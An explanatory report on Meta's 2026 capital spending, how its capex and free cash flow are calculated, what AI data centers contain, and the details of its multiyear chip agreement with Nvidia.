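# Meta's 2026 AI capital spending and its chip deal with Nvidia

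## What counts as capital spending, and what does an AI data center need?

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It is spending heavily on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run its apps and artificial intelligence (AI). In its latest forecast, Meta expects capital spending of $135-145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Much of that money goes to chips, and in February 2026 Meta signed a multiyear agreement to deploy millions of them from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

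Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its mostly free apps on an average day, and businesses pay to show them ads. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion, of which $196.2 billion came from ads. The other $4.8 billion came from sources such as paid business messaging on WhatsApp, virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. Ads made up a similar share in the third quarter of 2026, bringing in $63.06 billion of the $64.60 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

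This makes Meta unusual among the companies building AI data centers on this scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run large cloud businesses, which rent out computers in their data centers to other companies, so they already have a way to sell any capacity they don't need. In May 2026 TechRadar put Amazon's share of the cloud market at a third, with Microsoft and Google together holding another third. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's cloud business took in $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

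Meta has had nothing comparable. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that outside companies asked for computing capacity almost every week, but added that "we haven't done that yet". In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell its excess capacity. Gioino (2026) attributed a jump of more than 7% in Meta's share price to that report. On its earnings call later that month, Meta (2026) still listed selling computing power directly only as a possibility. For now, Meta has to recover the cost of its computers almost entirely through its own products, mainly through ads.

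### The accounting terms

Capital expenditures, or capex, are what a company spends on long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. Meta's capex figure includes purchases of property and equipment plus principal payments on finance leases. A finance lease is a rental agreement so close to a purchase that accountants treat it as one. Meta records the equipment on its balance sheet along with a matching debt, which it pays off in installments. Each installment includes interest and principal, which is the part that reduces the debt. Only the principal counts as capex, and it counts when Meta pays it, which can be years after the equipment arrives.

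Meta says it adds purchases and lease principal together because the total shows how much property and equipment the business needs, whether it buys or leases them. Lease principal has been a small part of the total so far. In 2024 Meta spent $37.3 billion on purchases and paid $2.0 billion of lease principal, for capex of $39.2 billion. In 2025 purchases were $69.7 billion and lease principal was $2.5 billion, for capex of $72.2 billion, up 84% from 2024.

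Guidance is a company's published forecast of its results or spending, usually a range that it updates each quarter. In October 2025, for example, Meta forecast capex of $70-72 billion for the year, narrowing its earlier range of $66-72 billion. Actual capex was $72.22 billion, slightly above the range.

Operating cash flow is the cash a company produces by running its business, before subtracting capex. It is often larger than profit because some expenses that reduce profit involve no cash payment at the time. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta's net income, its profit after tax, was $22.77 billion. Its expenses included $5.41 billion of depreciation and amortization (explained below) and $5.89 billion of employee pay in shares. Adding those back, along with about $2.1 billion of other adjustments for things like deferred taxes and the timing of bills, gives operating cash flow of $36.21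 billion.

Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. The first column below shows this calculation for that same quarter, and the other two show it for full years.

| Billions of dollars | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Full year 2024 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 36.21 | 91.33 | 115.80 |
| Minus purchases of property and equipment | 21.38 | 37.26 | 69.69 |
| Minus principal payments on finance leases | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
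| Free cash flow | 14.08 | 52.10 | 43.59 |

Meta's free cash flow fell by $8.5 billion in 2025 because capex grew by $33.0 billion, while cash from its operations grew by $24.5 billion. Gerut reported that free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after capex of $34.9 billion. When free cash flow is negative, a company has to draw on savings or raise money from outside.

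Meta warns investors against treating free cash flow as spare cash. The calculation does not subtract dividends or taxes on employees' share awards, for which Meta paid $1.34 billion and $4.27 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. US accounting rules do not define free cash flow, so other companies may calculate it without the lease payments that Meta includes.

### Buying a server and renting one

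Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life as a yearly expense. (Amortization does the same for assets without physical form, such as patents.) Suppose Meta pays $11 billion for servers on the first day of a year. The purchase immediately reduces its cash, and its free cash flow for that year, by $11 billion. Its profit doesn't fall at once, because the company has exchanged cash for machines it can keep using. If it spreads the cost evenly over 5.5 years, the useful life that Meta (2025) adopted for certain servers and network assets, the expense is $2 billion a year. In the third year, Meta spends nothing more on the servers except to run them, but depreciation still reduces pre-tax profit by $2 billion.

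Capex and depreciation add up to the same total over an asset's life, but depreciation comes later, so the gap between them in a given year gets very large when capex is climbing quickly. Meta bought $69.7 billion of property and equipment in 2025, while its depreciation and amortization for the year came to $18.6 billion, much of it on things it had bought earlier. Most of the cost of the 2025 purchases will therefore reduce profits in 2026 and later. Depreciation on some of them had not begun, since it starts only when an asset goes into use. At the end of 2025 Meta had $50.5 billion of construction in progress, up from $26.8 billion a year before, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* on edgar.tools, a website that republishes company filings.

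Renting works differently. When Meta uses computers in another company's cloud, it generally acquires no asset and so has nothing to depreciate. The rent is an expense for the period in which Meta uses the machines, and it lowers profit and operating cash flow at roughly the same time. Rent of $2 billion a year would reduce pre-tax profit by as much as the $11 billion purchase above, without adding a dollar to capex. (The comparison is rough. Rent normally covers the owner's electricity, staff and profit margin as well as the hardware.)

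Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in October 2025 that the company would both build its own infrastructure and contract with outside cloud providers. In January 2026, Meta said it expected most of that year's growth in expenses to come from infrastructure costs, which it said consisted of cloud rental, depreciation and the running costs of its data centers.

Capex therefore leaves out part of what Meta pays for computing, possibly a large part. In *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Meta disclosed $237.67 billion of contracts that it could not cancel as of March 31, 2026. Most of this was for outside cloud capacity, servers and networks, data centers and consumer hardware. Meta disclosed another $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet started, for data centers, network infrastructure and space in other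 companies' data centers, with terms of up to 30 years. Both totals cover many years, so they are not comparable to a single year's capex. Some of the money will count as capex when Meta receives equipment or pays down finance leases, and Meta will record the rest as expenses.

In early December 2026, Meta was close to two deals to rent more AI computing power, each worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026). The terms were still under negotiation. If the deals go through as ordinary cloud rental, their cost will appear in Meta's expenses year by year, not in its capex.

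### What goes into an AI data center

An AI model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers. Running one means multiplying and adding those numbers billions or trillions of times, and the equipment in an AI data center exists to do that arithmetic quickly and without interruption. The main parts are:

- GPUs, or graphics processing units, which do most of the AI calculation. Engineers first designed them to draw images on screens, a job that involves many simple sums at once, and AI models need the same kind of work.
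- CPUs, or central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. In an AI server they prepare data, feed work to the GPUs and handle everything that does not split neatly into parallel sums.
- Memory, which holds the model's numbers and the data in use. GPUs calculate so fast that they often stand idle until the next numbers arrive, so manufacturers place very fast memory right beside the processor.
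- Networking equipment: the cables, switches and specialized chips that let thousands of GPUs work on one job, and that connect the site to the outside world.
- The land and the building itself.
- Power equipment, such as substations, transformers and backup supplies.
- Cooling. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the densest racks of GPUs need liquid running through them because moving air cannot carry the heat away fast enough.

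Developers measure these sites by the electricity they can draw, since power limits how many chips a site can run. The largest are usually measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. In July 2026 Meta and the investment company BlackRock announced a 1 GW data center in El Paso, Texas. At full load, it would use roughly as much electricity as 800,000 average American homes. One of the two rental deals under discussion in December covers about 375 megawatts, a bit more than a third of the El Paso site's capacity.

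Meta's accounts show only roughly how the money divides among these parts. At the end of 2025 the company owned servers and network assets that had cost $98.0 billion, buildings that had cost $55.6 billion and land worth $3.7 billion, according to the table at edgar.tools. Servers and network assets make up about 62% of the total for those three categories. The table has no separate line for chips, memory, power or cooling. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, servers and network equipment were about 60% of technical infrastructure, according to a filing that edgar.tools (2026) also reproduces, and data center land, buildings and related assets were the rest. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because Meta's buildings presumably include offices. They also describe assets accumulated over years, and a single year's purchases could divide quite differently.

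The parts also wear out at different speeds. A building can last for decades, while a server may be worth replacing after five or six years. Meta plans around this difference. Li said on the July 2026 call that the company is building data centers and networks now for 2028 and beyond, and will decide on servers later. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta can leave part of a building empty and avoid buying the chips. That would still waste some money, but much less than if Meta had filled the building with GPUs that then aged.

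### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. Computers repeatedly run data through the model, compare its output with what it should have been, and slightly adjust the model's numbers. Because this takes enormous amounts of data, a large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. The GPUs work on one job and constantly exchange results, so one slow machine or a congested network can hold up all the others. Training puts a heavy, sustained load on the chips, network, power supply and cooling. The site can be far from the model's eventual users because nobody needs an instant answer during training.

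Inference is the computation that a finished model does whenever someone uses it. A single request needs far less work than training, and one machine or a small group can usually handle it. But requests arrive by the million, their number varies with the time of day, and people expect a response in moments. Fast memory matters a great deal because the chips must read through much of the model's data repeatedly to produce an answer. A company also pays for inference for as long as people use the product, even after the training run is finished.

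Meta does a lot of both training and inference. On the July 2026 call, Zuckerberg said that "a substantial amount" of its computing power goes to training models, and that the rest supports its existing business and new products. Users don't see much of the inference. Earlier in 2026, Meta began running every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels, its short-video section, through a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The LLM labels each post by features such as topic and tone, and Instagram's systems can use those labels to help choose what to show people.

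The cost of inference also shapes how Meta builds its models. Li explained in October 2025 that the company's advertising model, GEM, is too big and complex to run affordably every time Meta chooses an ad. Meta instead transfers what GEM has learned to smaller models, which choose the ads when someone opens the app.

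## How much will Meta spend in 2026, and why has the figure risen?

Meta expects to spend $135-145 billion in 2026, roughly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. Its first forecast, in January 2026, was $115-135 billion. The midpoint has since risen from $125 billion to $140 billion. Two-thirds of that rise came in April, when Meta attributed the increase mainly to more expensive components.

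### How the forecast changed

Before giving a figure for 2026, Meta (2025) said in its third-quarter 2025 results that the dollar growth of its capex would be "notably larger" in 2026 than in 2025. Meta then expected to spend $70-72 billion in 2025, which was $31-33 billion more than in 2024. Another increase of the same size would have brought 2026 spending to $101-105 billion, so that range was a rough minimum for what Meta was planning. Meta explained that it needed more computing power than it had expected three months earlier.

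The table shows each forecast, along with the capex that Meta reported on the same day for the quarter just ended.

| Date | Forecast for 2026 capex | Midpoint | What Meta said about it | Capex in the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2025 | "Notably larger" dollar growth than in 2025 | None | Computing needs had grown more than expected | $19.37 billion |
| January 28, 2026 | $115-135 billion | $125 billion | More investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business | $22.14 billion |
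| April 29, 2026 | $125-145 billion | $135 billion | Higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs for future years | $19.84 billion |
| July 29, 2026 | $130-145 billion | $137.5 billion | Narrowed the range, with no reason in the press release | $31.08 billion |
| October 21, 2026 | $135-145 billion | $140 billion | Narrowed the range again | $34.91 billion |

Meta Superintelligence Labs, listed in the January row, is the division that develops Meta's most advanced AI models. The core business is Meta's apps and the advertising on them.

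In April Meta raised both ends of the range by $10 billion. In July and October it raised only the lower end, by $5 billion each time, and left the upper end at $145 billion. Companies often do this as the year goes on and the lowest outcomes become impossible. Meta called the July change a narrowing, while Sharma and Kyal (2026), analysts at S&P Global, wrote that management had raised its outlook. Both descriptions are fair, since the range narrowed and its midpoint rose. But Meta had allowed for $145 billion since April, so neither the July nor the October change necessarily means that it added projects.

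Wall Street's forecasts rose by a similar amount. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that collects analysts' estimates, put the consensus for 2026 at about $140 billion just before the October results. According to Gerut, that was up more than $14 billion from April. Analysts' forecasts had started close to the middle of Meta's January range and ended close to the middle of its October range.

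### Higher prices or more computing?

Capex can rise because Meta buys more equipment, because the equipment costs more, or for both reasons. In October 2025 and January 2026, Meta said it wanted more computing power, but in April, Meta (2026) talked mostly about the price of equipment.

The April release does not give separate figures for the two causes of the $10 billion increase, which were higher component prices and spending on data centers that will provide capacity in later years. If component prices were the larger cause, they presumably accounted for more than $5 billion. The increase may therefore have bought Meta little or no extra computing power in 2026.

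The release doesn't name the components either. Memory is probably the most important, since its price rose steeply from late 2025 into 2026 and AI servers need a lot of it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the very fast memory beside a GPU, is made of stacked DRAM chips. It takes roughly three times as much silicon as ordinary DRAM to hold the same amount of data, so when a manufacturer moves production to HBM, the supply of ordinary memory falls by much more than the supply of HBM rises.

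That pushes up the price of both. The CPUs in AI servers use ordinary DRAM, as do phones and laptops, so all their makers compete for what is left. A new memory factory takes years to build, and demand grew much faster than factories could be added. Otto expected spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025. Meta is one of several very large customers that tried to buy far more at the same time.

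As a hypothetical example, suppose Meta plans to spend $60 billion on servers, including $12 billion for memory. If memory prices rise by 50%, the same servers cost $66 billion. To stay within $60 billion, Meta would have to buy about 9% fewer servers. If it instead pays the extra $6 billion and spreads the cost over 5.5 years, its depreciation rises by about $1.1 billion a year.

Most of the growth since 2025 almost certainly comes from more buildings and machines, not higher prices. The October midpoint is about $68 billion above what Meta spent in 2025, while the whole April increase was $10 billion, though the January forecast may already have included some price rises.

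### A very large fourth quarter

Meta spent $85.83 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. To finish the year within its range, it has to spend another $49-59 billion in the fourth.

| Capex, billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 13.69 | 19.84 | 45% |
| Second quarter | 17.01 | 31.08 | 83% |
| Third quarter | 19.37 | 34.91 | 80% |
| Fourth quarter | 22.14 | 49.17-59.17 (implied) | 122-167% |
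| Full year | 72.22 | 135-145 (forecast) | 87-101% |

Meta would have to spend 41% more in the fourth quarter than in the third, its highest so far, to reach even the low end of its full-year range. If it only matched the third quarter, its total for the year would be $120.7 billion, more than $14 billion below the range.

The timing of deliveries and payments may be part of the explanation. AI servers arrive in large batches, and a shipment that slips from late September to early October can move billions of dollars from one quarter to the next. Analysts had expected capex of about $41 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *Meta周三公布第三季财报 彭博预估营收633亿美元* (2026). Meta spent about $6 billion less, but raised the bottom of its full-year range on the day it reported the shortfall. That is consistent with delayed spending, though the analysts may have misjudged how spending would be spread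 across the year.

A delay of that size would account for only part of the jump. If the $6 billion had been spent in the third quarter, Meta's spending would have been $41 billion that quarter and would need to be $43-53 billion in the fourth. The low end looks like steady growth, but the high end is still a steep increase.

Meta's balance sheet also suggests that it had unpaid bills at the end of June 2026. Its property and equipment rose by $49.3 billion after depreciation in the first half of the year, but cash purchases minus depreciation explain only about $36.8 billion of that. The other $12.6 billion or so is probably mostly equipment and construction that Meta had received but not paid for, plus assets it had taken on under finance leases. Those bills count as capex when Meta pays them. It has probably paid many of them already, but the same lag can push third-quarter costs into fourth-quarter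 capex.

Lease payments are a less likely explanation. Meta paid $0.84 billion of finance-lease principal in the first quarter and $0.96 billion in the second. For leases alone to lift capex from $34.9 billion to $49 billion, these payments would have to rise to around $15 billion in a single quarter. At the end of September, Meta had signed $355.7 billion of leases for data centers and energy facilities that had not yet started, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). But their start dates run from 2026 to 2036, some may not be finance leases, and tenants normally pay off the principal over many years, so only an unusually large upfront payment would make much difference to one quarter.

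The remaining possibility is that Meta really is building much faster. On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg said the company was building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years with Muse, its new personal AI agent (Meta, 2026). An agent carries out tasks for its user, such as shopping, and he described Muse as "very compute-intensive to run" for now. He also said Meta had not yet found the limit of how much computing power it could usefully apply to its core business. These are reasons to want more capacity over several years, but they don't explain why so much of the cost should fall between October and December.

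Meta's record suggests taking the forecast seriously. In October 2025, its range for the year implied fourth-quarter capex of $19.9-21.9 billion, and it spent $22.1 billion. But that range was $2 billion wide, while the one Meta published in October 2026, with about ten weeks of the year left, is $10 billion wide. The company seems much less sure how much it will pay for before December 31. Any payments that slip past that date will move from the 2026 total to the 2027 total, without changing what Meta builds.

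### The separate forecast for total expenses

Meta also publishes a forecast for total expenses, which is easy to confuse with its capex forecast. Total expenses are the costs Meta subtracts from revenue to get operating profit, including pay, cloud rental, electricity, marketing, legal costs and depreciation. Since depreciation comes from capex, adding the two forecasts would count some costs twice.

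In January Meta expected total expenses of $162-169 billion in 2026, up from $117.7 billion in 2025. In April it left this forecast unchanged, even though it added $10 billion to capex. In July it raised the lower end to $165 billion because of $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter. The October range was $175-179 billion, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

The October increase almost exactly matches the charge for a legal settlement, so it doesn't appear to reflect higher AI costs. Xinhua reported that Meta's third-quarter expenses included a $9.89 billion charge for its agreement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, the October range would be about $165-169 billion, the same as in July. Excluding the second-quarter legal charges as well lowers it to about $163-167 billion, which is within the range Meta gave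 in January.

Since January, Meta has raised the midpoint of its capex forecast by $15 billion, but its expense forecast, excluding these legal charges, has not risen. One reason is that capex is added to expenses gradually, through depreciation. If Meta bought an extra $10 billion of servers and put them to use halfway through the year, they would add only about $0.9 billion to its 2026 expenses. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May, which cost it $1.18 billion in severance but should reduce its spending on pay.

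However, the buildout is already adding to Meta's expenses. Depreciation and amortization came to $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Total expenses were $127.1 billion over the first three quarters, including $51.6 billion in the third, according to Meta (2026). The full-year forecast therefore implies $48-52 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $41.7 billion in the third excluding the settlement. New equipment going into use probably explains some of the increase.

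Hours before the October results, a New Mexico judge in another case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, Gerut reported. Meta plans to appeal. If it had to record the full amount in 2026, its total expenses would be far above the forecast range.

### What Meta has said about 2027

Meta has not given a capex figure for 2027, including in its July press release. In April, Li told an analyst that the company was still working out how much capacity it would need, according to a transcript from 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Li also said Meta had "continued to underestimate" its computing needs even while expanding quickly.

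In October Meta again declined to be specific but said it expected to keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects, according to 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). It also predicted strong revenue growth for 2027. 杨 reported that Meta expects the loss at Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses division, to shrink from $18-19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027.

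If Meta spends $49-59 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and keeps up that pace, its 2027 capex will be around $200-235 billion. The underlying pace would be lower if late deliveries inflated that quarter. Analysts' forecasts for the whole industry imply a similar figure. Otto expected technology infrastructure spending to rise by about half in 2027, to $1.2 trillion, and the same growth at Meta would take its capex from $140 billion to about $213 billion. However, Meta could easily grow faster or slower than the industry.

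In October 2025, Zuckerberg said that if highly advanced AI took longer than expected, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business and, in the worst case, slow construction for a while, according to The Star's *Meta forecasts bigger capital costs next year* (2025). Meta's plan to choose servers later than buildings would help it cut back.

As of its October filing, Meta's contracts already required it to pay about $121.4 billion in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier, according to 金融界. Some of that money is for cloud rental and electricity, so the total is not a minimum for capex. Still, Meta generally can't cancel these contracts on its own, so it would have to make most of any sudden cuts elsewhere.

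## What did Meta agree to buy from Nvidia?

Meta agreed to use millions of Nvidia GPUs over several years, along with Nvidia's CPUs, network switches and security technology. The two companies announced the agreement on February 17, 2026, and a further expansion on October 26. They gave no price on either date.

Meta (2026) announced a "multi-year strategic partnership" but gave no number of chips. On the same day, Nvidia posted that the partnership would enable the deployment of "millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs", as TechSpot reported.

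Rubin is the generation of Nvidia GPUs after Blackwell, and Vera is a newer generation of its CPUs than Grace. Nvidia often sells a CPU and a GPU generation together, as Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

| Part of the deal | What it does | What the companies announced in February |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin GPUs | Train and run AI models | "Millions" of them |
| Grace CPUs without GPUs | Run databases and other ordinary software | The first large deployment of this kind |
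| Vera CPUs without GPUs | Do the same work, and support AI agents | "Potential" for large-scale use in 2027 |
| Spectrum-X Ethernet | Connects racks of GPUs to each other | Meta has adopted it across its infrastructure |
| Confidential Computing | Protects data while a chip is working on it | Meta has adopted it for WhatsApp |
| Joint engineering | Makes Meta's AI models run faster on Nvidia's chips | Engineers from both companies will work together |

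### How a rack of GPUs works

The largest AI models don't fit on one GPU, so Nvidia sells whole racks, which are tall cabinets where dozens of GPUs work as one computer. Its main design is called NVL72, after its 72 GPUs.

Meta builds its own version of the Blackwell NVL72, called Catalina. It has disclosed a cluster of 83,000 GPUs in Catalina racks, spread across five buildings, according to Lockwood (2026), in *Meta's GB200 cluster*. (GB200 is a Grace Blackwell product.) The cluster consists of roughly 1,150 identical units, or pods. A parts list by Lockwood shows what is in each one:

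- Two racks hold 36 compute trays, flat boxes that slide in like drawers. Each tray has two GPUs and two Grace CPUs, so a pod has 72 of each. Nvidia's standard rack has only one CPU for every two GPUs.
- Eighteen switches connect the GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link, which is much faster than an ordinary network.
- Each tray has four network cards for exchanging data with GPUs elsewhere in the cluster, and two more for storage and other outside traffic.
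- Four more racks contain cooling equipment. Liquid carries heat from the chips to these racks, which pass it to the air.

If "millions" means at least two million GPUs, the deal covers at least 24 clusters of this size.

The GPUs need such fast links because many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few of the model's parts, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). The experts sit on different GPUs, so data has to move between GPUs for every token. Nvidia said in July 2026 that NVLink can carry a total of 260 terabytes per second in the Vera Rubin NVL72. That is about 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU.

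The newer rack should also be easier to build and cool. Its compute trays have no cables, fans or hoses, which Nvidia says cuts a tray's assembly time from hours to one minute. Its cooling liquid can enter at 45°C. Outdoor air can usually cool the liquid to that temperature, so a data center may not need chillers, the large refrigeration machines many sites use. According to Nvidia, the rack takes up the same floor space as the latest Blackwell version, so it should be easier to fit into buildings planned for Blackwell. Meta would still have to check the power supply and cooling, especially where it uses its own six-rack layout.

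A company that buys this system gets much more than GPUs from Nvidia. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists six main chips in the Rubin platform: the GPU, the CPU, the NVLink switch, a network card, an Ethernet switch, and BlueField-4, a processor that handles network and storage traffic.

### Why buy CPUs without GPUs?

Most of the software behind Meta's apps runs on servers with CPUs but no GPUs. Intel and AMD have long been the main suppliers of these CPUs, and Nvidia had sold few of its own for this purpose. Ben Bajarin, head of the consultancy Creative Strategies, said Meta's reason for using Nvidia's CPUs at scale was "the most interesting thing in this announcement", according to Axios' *Meta to buy millions more chips from Nvidia* (2026).

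These servers help recommend posts, among other jobs. When someone opens Instagram, CPUs look up what the person has watched and liked, collect posts that might interest them, and remove the ones they have already seen. GPUs or other AI chips score the remaining posts, and CPUs then put the feed together. CPUs also run databases and turn raw records into the clean data that AI models train on. If the CPUs are too slow, much more expensive GPUs sit idle.

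AI agents add another kind of work. Suppose a user asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, to find a cheap flight. A GPU runs the AI model, which selects a first step, such as opening an airline's website. A CPU runs the browser, loads the page and sends its text back to the model, which uses the text to select the next step. This may repeat dozens of times. The browser runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off software environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong.

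Companies train agents in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Nvidia says this can involve thousands to millions of sandboxes running at once, often with a CPU core (one of the independent processors within a CPU) for each. In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a rack of 256 Vera CPUs that can run more than 22,500 sandboxes. Each Vera has 88 cores, so the rack has 22,528, or about one per sandbox.

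Meta's reason for taking Grace, the older CPU, is less clear, since Vera was due later that year. xpu.pub (2026) offered three possible reasons. Server CPUs were scarce in early 2026, partly because Intel could not make enough, so Grace may have helped Meta make up a shortfall. Meta may also want to move to CPUs based on designs from Arm, a British chip company, as other large data center owners have done. Finally, using Grace could prepare Meta for Vera, which is also Arm-based.

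The second and third reasons both involve software. Programs built for Intel and AMD chips don't run directly on Arm chips, so engineers have to rebuild and test them, and sometimes rewrite parts. Once Meta has done this for Grace, moving to Vera or another Arm chip should take much less work. Meta would therefore benefit even if it didn't buy more CPUs from Nvidia.

### How efficient are the chips?

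Both companies emphasized performance per watt, the amount of computing a chip does for the power it uses. Suppose Meta's CPU servers use 100 megawatts at a site with no power to spare. New chips that do twice as much work per watt would need only 50 megawatts for the same job, and Meta could use the other 50 for GPUs.

Meta promised "substantial improvements" but gave no figure. The specific claims come from Nvidia:

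| Product | Nvidia's claim | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Grace CPU | Up to 2 times the performance per watt | Some back-end work, such as databases |
| Vera CPU | 2 times the efficiency and 50% more speed | Comparison with "traditional rack-scale CPUs" |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt as Grace Blackwell | A test by the cloud company CoreWeave with one AI model, DeepSeek-R1 |

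The Grace figure comes from Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center business. He told The Register that Grace can "deliver 2x the performance per watt on those back end workloads", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production* reports that Buck said Meta was already seeing gains of up to that size on certain workloads. Neither article names the chip Grace was compared with, and doubling the efficiency of a five-year-old server would be much less impressive than doubling that of a new one.

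Part of the advantage probably comes from memory. Grace and Vera use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones. Nvidia says Vera's memory moves data twice as fast as a general-purpose CPU's and uses half the power.

There is more outside evidence for Vera, though none from Meta. DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, found that Vera could support up to 1.6 times as many agents as other CPUs and coordinate their work up to 2.2 times as fast. DeepInfra designed and ran the tests on the software it uses for customers, but it got early access to the chip through an Nvidia program, and Nvidia published the results.

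The tenfold gain for Vera Rubin is the largest claim and the hardest to apply to Meta. CoreWeave measured it on working hardware, which makes it better evidence than a projection. But the test covered only inference with one mixture-of-experts model, the type that gains most from faster links between GPUs. The gain could be much smaller for training or for Meta's advertising models, and it does not apply to the Blackwell GPUs in the deal.

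### What the network adds

NVLink connects the GPUs within a rack or pod, but Meta needs a second network to connect thousands of racks. Spectrum-X is Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard technology for linking computers, with switches and network cards that Nvidia designed for AI.

Ordinary Ethernet is prone to congestion that delays large training runs, because it usually sends each stream of data along a fixed path. If several large streams share a cable, they slow down even when other cables have spare capacity.

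Suppose 16,000 GPUs calculate for 0.8 seconds and then exchange data for 0.2 seconds. If congestion doubles the exchange time, each step takes 1.2 seconds instead of 1.0. The cluster then does 17% less work in the same time, the same loss as switching off about 2,700 GPUs.

Nvidia says Spectrum-X reduces such delays in three ways. Adaptive routing spreads data across whichever paths are free. Congestion control makes senders slow down before a queue overflows. Telemetry, a constant stream of measurements, shows where problems are developing.

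These problems have grown with Meta's clusters. In 2022 a typical Meta training job used 128 to 512 GPUs, according to slides from Hot Chips (2025), a chip industry conference. A year later, jobs used 16,000, and by 2024-2025 Meta was building clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs.

The February agreement included integrating Nvidia's switches with FBOSS (the Facebook Open Switching System), the software Meta wrote to control its network switches. Meta can presumably run Nvidia's switches with many of the same tools it uses for other suppliers' equipment, which would make it easier to mix suppliers or change them later. This part of the deal was not entirely new, since Nvidia had announced in 2025 that Meta would use Spectrum-X.

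A new type of Spectrum-X switch with built-in optics could also save power, but perhaps not at Meta. Tom's Hardware reported that switches and the optical parts that connect them can use up to 10% of a rack's power, and that the new type would reduce this. In July 2026 Nvidia named CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle's cloud business among the first companies to adopt it, but did not name Meta.

### Protecting WhatsApp messages during AI processing

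WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. This creates a problem for AI features such as summaries of long chats, because a phone may not be powerful enough to run the AI model and a server can't read the messages.

Meta's answer is a system called Private Processing, which relies partly on confidential computing hardware, according to TechInformed's *Meta commits to millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs*. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

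1. The server's chips send the phone a signed report that identifies them and the software they are running. If the report doesn't match what the phone expects, the phone sends nothing.
2. The phone encrypts the messages so that only a protected area of the server can unlock them.
3. The AI model works on the messages inside that area. The chips block access from the rest of the server, including its operating system and the staff who manage it.
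4. The server encrypts the answer and returns it to the phone.

Nvidia's role is to extend this protection to GPUs, because messages would otherwise be exposed when they moved from a protected CPU to the GPU that runs the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Vera is the first Nvidia CPU to support the protection across a whole rack, which should let Meta use larger models for private requests.

The protection is much stronger than a promise by Meta not to look at the data, but it has limits. Users have to trust that the chipmakers designed it correctly, and researchers have broken similar systems before. It also doesn't guard against flaws in the software inside the protected area.

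TechSpot reported that the companies plan to use Confidential Computing for other Meta products too, without saying which. The technology can also protect a software supplier's code or AI model from the server's owner.

### How firm is the agreement?

The companies' wording suggests different levels of commitment. Meta said it "has also adopted" Spectrum-X and Confidential Computing, so it had already made those decisions. "Will deploy" states a plan but does not establish that Meta has placed a binding order. Large-scale use of Vera CPUs in 2027 is described only as "potential", which is weaker still and leaves Meta free to use only a few. Nvidia's releases also carry a standard legal warning that its expectations about arrangements with other companies may be wrong.

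Some news reports went beyond what the companies announced. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) reported that Meta would buy millions of Vera Rubin GPUs and "a similar number" of Grace CPUs. Nvidia's figure of "millions" also included Blackwell GPUs, and the company gave no number for Grace CPUs.

The partnership covers both Meta's own data centers and the cloud (Burke, 2026, *Will NVIDIA's Meta Deal Ignite a CPU Supercycle?*). Meta may therefore rent some of the chips it deploys instead of buying them, and that rent would generally not count as capex.

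The companies did not disclose:

- **The price.** Outsiders can only estimate it.
- **The number of chips.** "Millions" could mean two million or several times that. The split between Blackwell and Rubin matters too, because the two generations differ in price and performance.
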